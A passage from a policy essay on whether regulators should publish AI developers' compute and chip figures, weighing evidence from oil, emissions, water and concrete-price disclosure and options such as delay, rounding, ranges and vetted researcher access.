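The oil data are the closest match for AI in that the industry is small and concentrated. All 290 importers must report, but EIA's weekly sample includes only 105 of them and aims to cover at least 90% of the volume. According to EIA's *Company Level Imports Explanatory Notes*, the public can see the importer's name, the product, the quantity, the country it came from, the port, and the refinery that processed it, so a competitor can see much of a company's supply chain. The monthly form takes each importer about 1.35 hours,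 or 16 hours a year.

Even this series has gaps. When a company reports incorrectly, EIA may estimate its imports and add them to the national total but not to the company file, so the figures for named companies don't add up to the total. A compute register would need the same kind of notice explaining the difference, or readers might think it represents secret chips.

### Did publication change what companies did?

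Toxic releases have fallen while the chemical industry's contribution to the economy has grown, according to an EPA announcement in Oklahoma Farm Report's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). That trend alone is weak evidence that publication reduced releases, because new equipment and other environmental laws could also have reduced them, and there is no comparison with similar factories that did not have to publish.

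The greenhouse-gas programme offers a better test because it has a threshold. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants that had to report under the programme with plants that didn't, before and after it began. The reporting plants reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to the others, and the effect was larger for plants owned by listed companies. But companies with both kinds of plant shifted some emissions to the plants that didn't report, so the total fell by less than the published figures suggest.

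This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They may not have, because reporting plants were larger and cheap natural gas was changing the industry at the time. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found a similar reduction of 7.9% across industrial facilities after EPA published their data. Measuring emissions without publishing them had no such effect. Tomar attributes the reduction to managers comparing their sites with competitors' and worrying about future regulation. If that is right, a confidential report to EPA would not have been enough.

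The estimated effect of disclosure is larger for drinking water. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations, and the larger ones had to mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) used data on 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and estimate that the rule reduced violations by 30 to 44% among those that had to mail the report.

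Publication can also backfire in a market with few sellers. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping buyers would shop around. Prices rose 15 to 20% within a year. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) conclude that the figures helped sellers to stop undercutting one another. They had no market without published prices for comparison, but found that neither higher costs nor a stronger economy explained the increase.

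None of these studies shows how AI developers would respond. Almost everyone wants less pollution and fewer violations, so a bad figure embarrasses a company, but a large compute figure might impress investors. The power plants' response is a more direct warning, since developers might also move work into categories they didn't have to report.

### The arguments over naming AI developers

Google's objection that training compute could expose its methods has some merit when a rule asks for many details at once. But a trade secret in one field of a report need not keep the other fields confidential, as the toxic-release reports show, and oil importers have to publish more about their suppliers than a chip total would reveal about a developer. Anthropic has also disclosed its compute spending, the types of chip it uses and its main supply contracts in its prospectus. A competitor would struggle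 to argue that a rounded chip count is far more sensitive than those disclosures.

Google also mentioned attackers, and the Commerce Department called the information in its proposed reports extremely sensitive. A foreign government could use exact figures to judge how much it had to build to catch up, and any locations to choose which sites to watch or sabotage. This is a good reason to publish company totals without addresses, though satellite images and permits already reveal many of the largest sites. Public reports that name companies could also leave out the most dangerous material in the Commerce Department's proposal, such as test results on biological weapons and the measures that protect model weights.

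Published figures might also make companies race harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to go faster. In the model, the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skimp.

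The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that teams can observe capability directly. A chip count from last quarter is a weaker signal, and developers can already read Epoch AI's estimates. Poor information can also cause a race. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had far fewer long-range missiles than predicted. The United States still continued to expand its own missile force, so better information did not end the race.

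California's legislature made the case for public accountability by finding that developers' voluntary reporting was uneven. Compute figures could help the public check companies' promises. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not delivered it. Outsiders could not check either the promise or the report. A published total broken down by purpose might have settled the matter, though a total alone would not have.

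Sceptics can fairly reply that compute does not measure safety. A careful developer and a careless one might have the same number of chips, so ranking companies by compute could reward size rather than safety. Compute figures help hold a company accountable mainly when it has made a promise about compute, or when compute determines whether a law applies to it.

Industry totals would be enough for much of the forecasting that Sastry and colleagues have in mind, and the broadest total would pass the p-percent rule. Figures for named companies matter more for questions about competition, such as whether the leaders are extending their lead or how much computing a new company needs to catch up. An analyst with only a total could not tell whether five companies had each doubled their chip stock or one had increased its stock tenfold while the others added nothing.

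Published figures also let outsiders check the regulator. *Rethinking Bank Regulation* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2006) compared banking rules in more than 150 countries. Rules that made banks disclose accurate information were associated with better banking systems, while stronger powers for official supervisors generally were not. This is a correlation, and countries with good disclosure rules may also have better courts and less corruption. Depositors and investors also have a reason to read a bank's accounts, because they can lose money.

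Compute reports would have fewer such readers, but those few could be useful. If a regulator published a list of training runs and their sizes, Epoch AI or a former employee could notice that one was missing. If the list were confidential, probably no one would question a regulator that overlooked a run or chose not to ask about it.

### Delay

Agencies can wait to publish named figures until they are less sensitive, as EIA does with oil imports. Companies in its weekly sample report their imports in confidence, and EIA uses these reports to publish a prompt national estimate. About two months after the end of each month, it publishes that month's imports by company.

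A short delay would hide more in AI than it does in oil. If a company's chip stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as fast as the industry's, a figure published two months late would be about 85% of its current stock. A six-month delay would lower that to 62%, and a year's delay to 38%. A rival couldn't plan its next purchase with much confidence from a year-old figure, but historians and forecasters could still use it.

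A delay is easier to justify for a training run than for a chip stock. A developer could report the run to the government before it starts, and the public could see the figure six months after the model's release. By then customers and rivals would have tested the model. The rule would also need a fixed limit, such as two years after the run ended, because otherwise runs for models that are never released would stay secret forever.

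Delaying publication does little to protect facts that don't change. A data centre will be in the same place in two years, and a supplier contract may last for ten. Long delays also weaken accountability, because the managers responsible may have left and the policy debate may have moved on. EIA no longer collects data on oil storage capacity every year, partly because companies can build tanks or switch them to other products so quickly that the data soon lose their value.

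### Rounding and ranges

Figures published under a company's name don't have to be exact. The countries that declare their civil plutonium, for example, round most of their figures to the nearest 100 kg. The right amount of rounding depends on the size of the company. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 chips would change a stock of 2 million by at most 2.5%, but a company with 40,000 chips would appear to have none.

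Rounding to one significant figure avoids that problem but distorts growth. If a company's chip stock rose from 1.4 million to 1.6 million, or 14%, the published figure would double from 1 million to 2 million. With two significant figures, readers would see the actual change.

Rounding also hides less than it seems to when other facts are public. Suppose a developer publishes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a dense model and competitors know that it trained on 50 trillion tokens. The true compute lies between 2.5 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model method gives between 830 billion and 1.17 trillion parameters. Competitors would then know the model's size to within about 17%. Keeping the token count secret would hide the model's size better than rounding compute to one significant digit.

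Ranges are simpler to read and can be much wider. The Toxics Release Inventory lets facilities report many releases below 1,000 pounds as a range. For chips, an agency might use ranges of 30,000 to 100,000, 100,000 to 300,000, and 300,000 to 1 million. A company growing 2.6-fold a year would move up a range about every 14 months, which is frequent enough to show whether it is keeping pace. The ranges would not show which of two companies in the same range has more chips.

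A company's chip stock is easiest to estimate when the company changes range. At the same rate of growth, the stock increases by about 27% in a quarter. If a company moved into the range above 300,000 in a quarterly list, readers could infer that it had just passed that number and probably had no more than 380,000 chips. An annual list would make the estimate less precise, because the stock could then be anywhere up to 780,000.

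### Access for approved researchers

An agency can let selected researchers work with the figures instead of publishing them. The Census Bureau runs secure centres where sworn researchers analyse company data, and staff check the results before researchers can take them out. EIA also lets outside researchers apply for confidential data. Applicants take training, sign a non-disclosure agreement and affirm their US citizenship, according to PRIA's *EIA Invites Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data*, and EIA expects only about 20 applicants a year.

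The small number of AI companies also limits what researchers can publish. A researcher may see every company's figures but can publish only results that pass the agency's confidentiality checks, and an average for five developers could fail those checks for the same reason as a total. The citizenship rule would exclude many people who study AI compute. An agency would also need to look closely at applicants who consult for a developer or hope to work for one.

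Access to the confidential reports would be most useful for checking outside estimates. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for several companies, and researchers could count how many contain the true figure. If they announced that 36 of 40 did, the public would know that the intervals were about as reliable as stated, but not which four had missed. If all 40 did, readers would learn that every company's figure lay within its published interval, but an agency might reasonably accept that small loss of secrecy.

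Other researchers would have to apply for access to repeat the comparison. The agency could reduce this problem by approving several independent teams and letting them publish their disagreements. It would also have to let them criticise its data, or the public would again depend on the agency to report its own mistakes.
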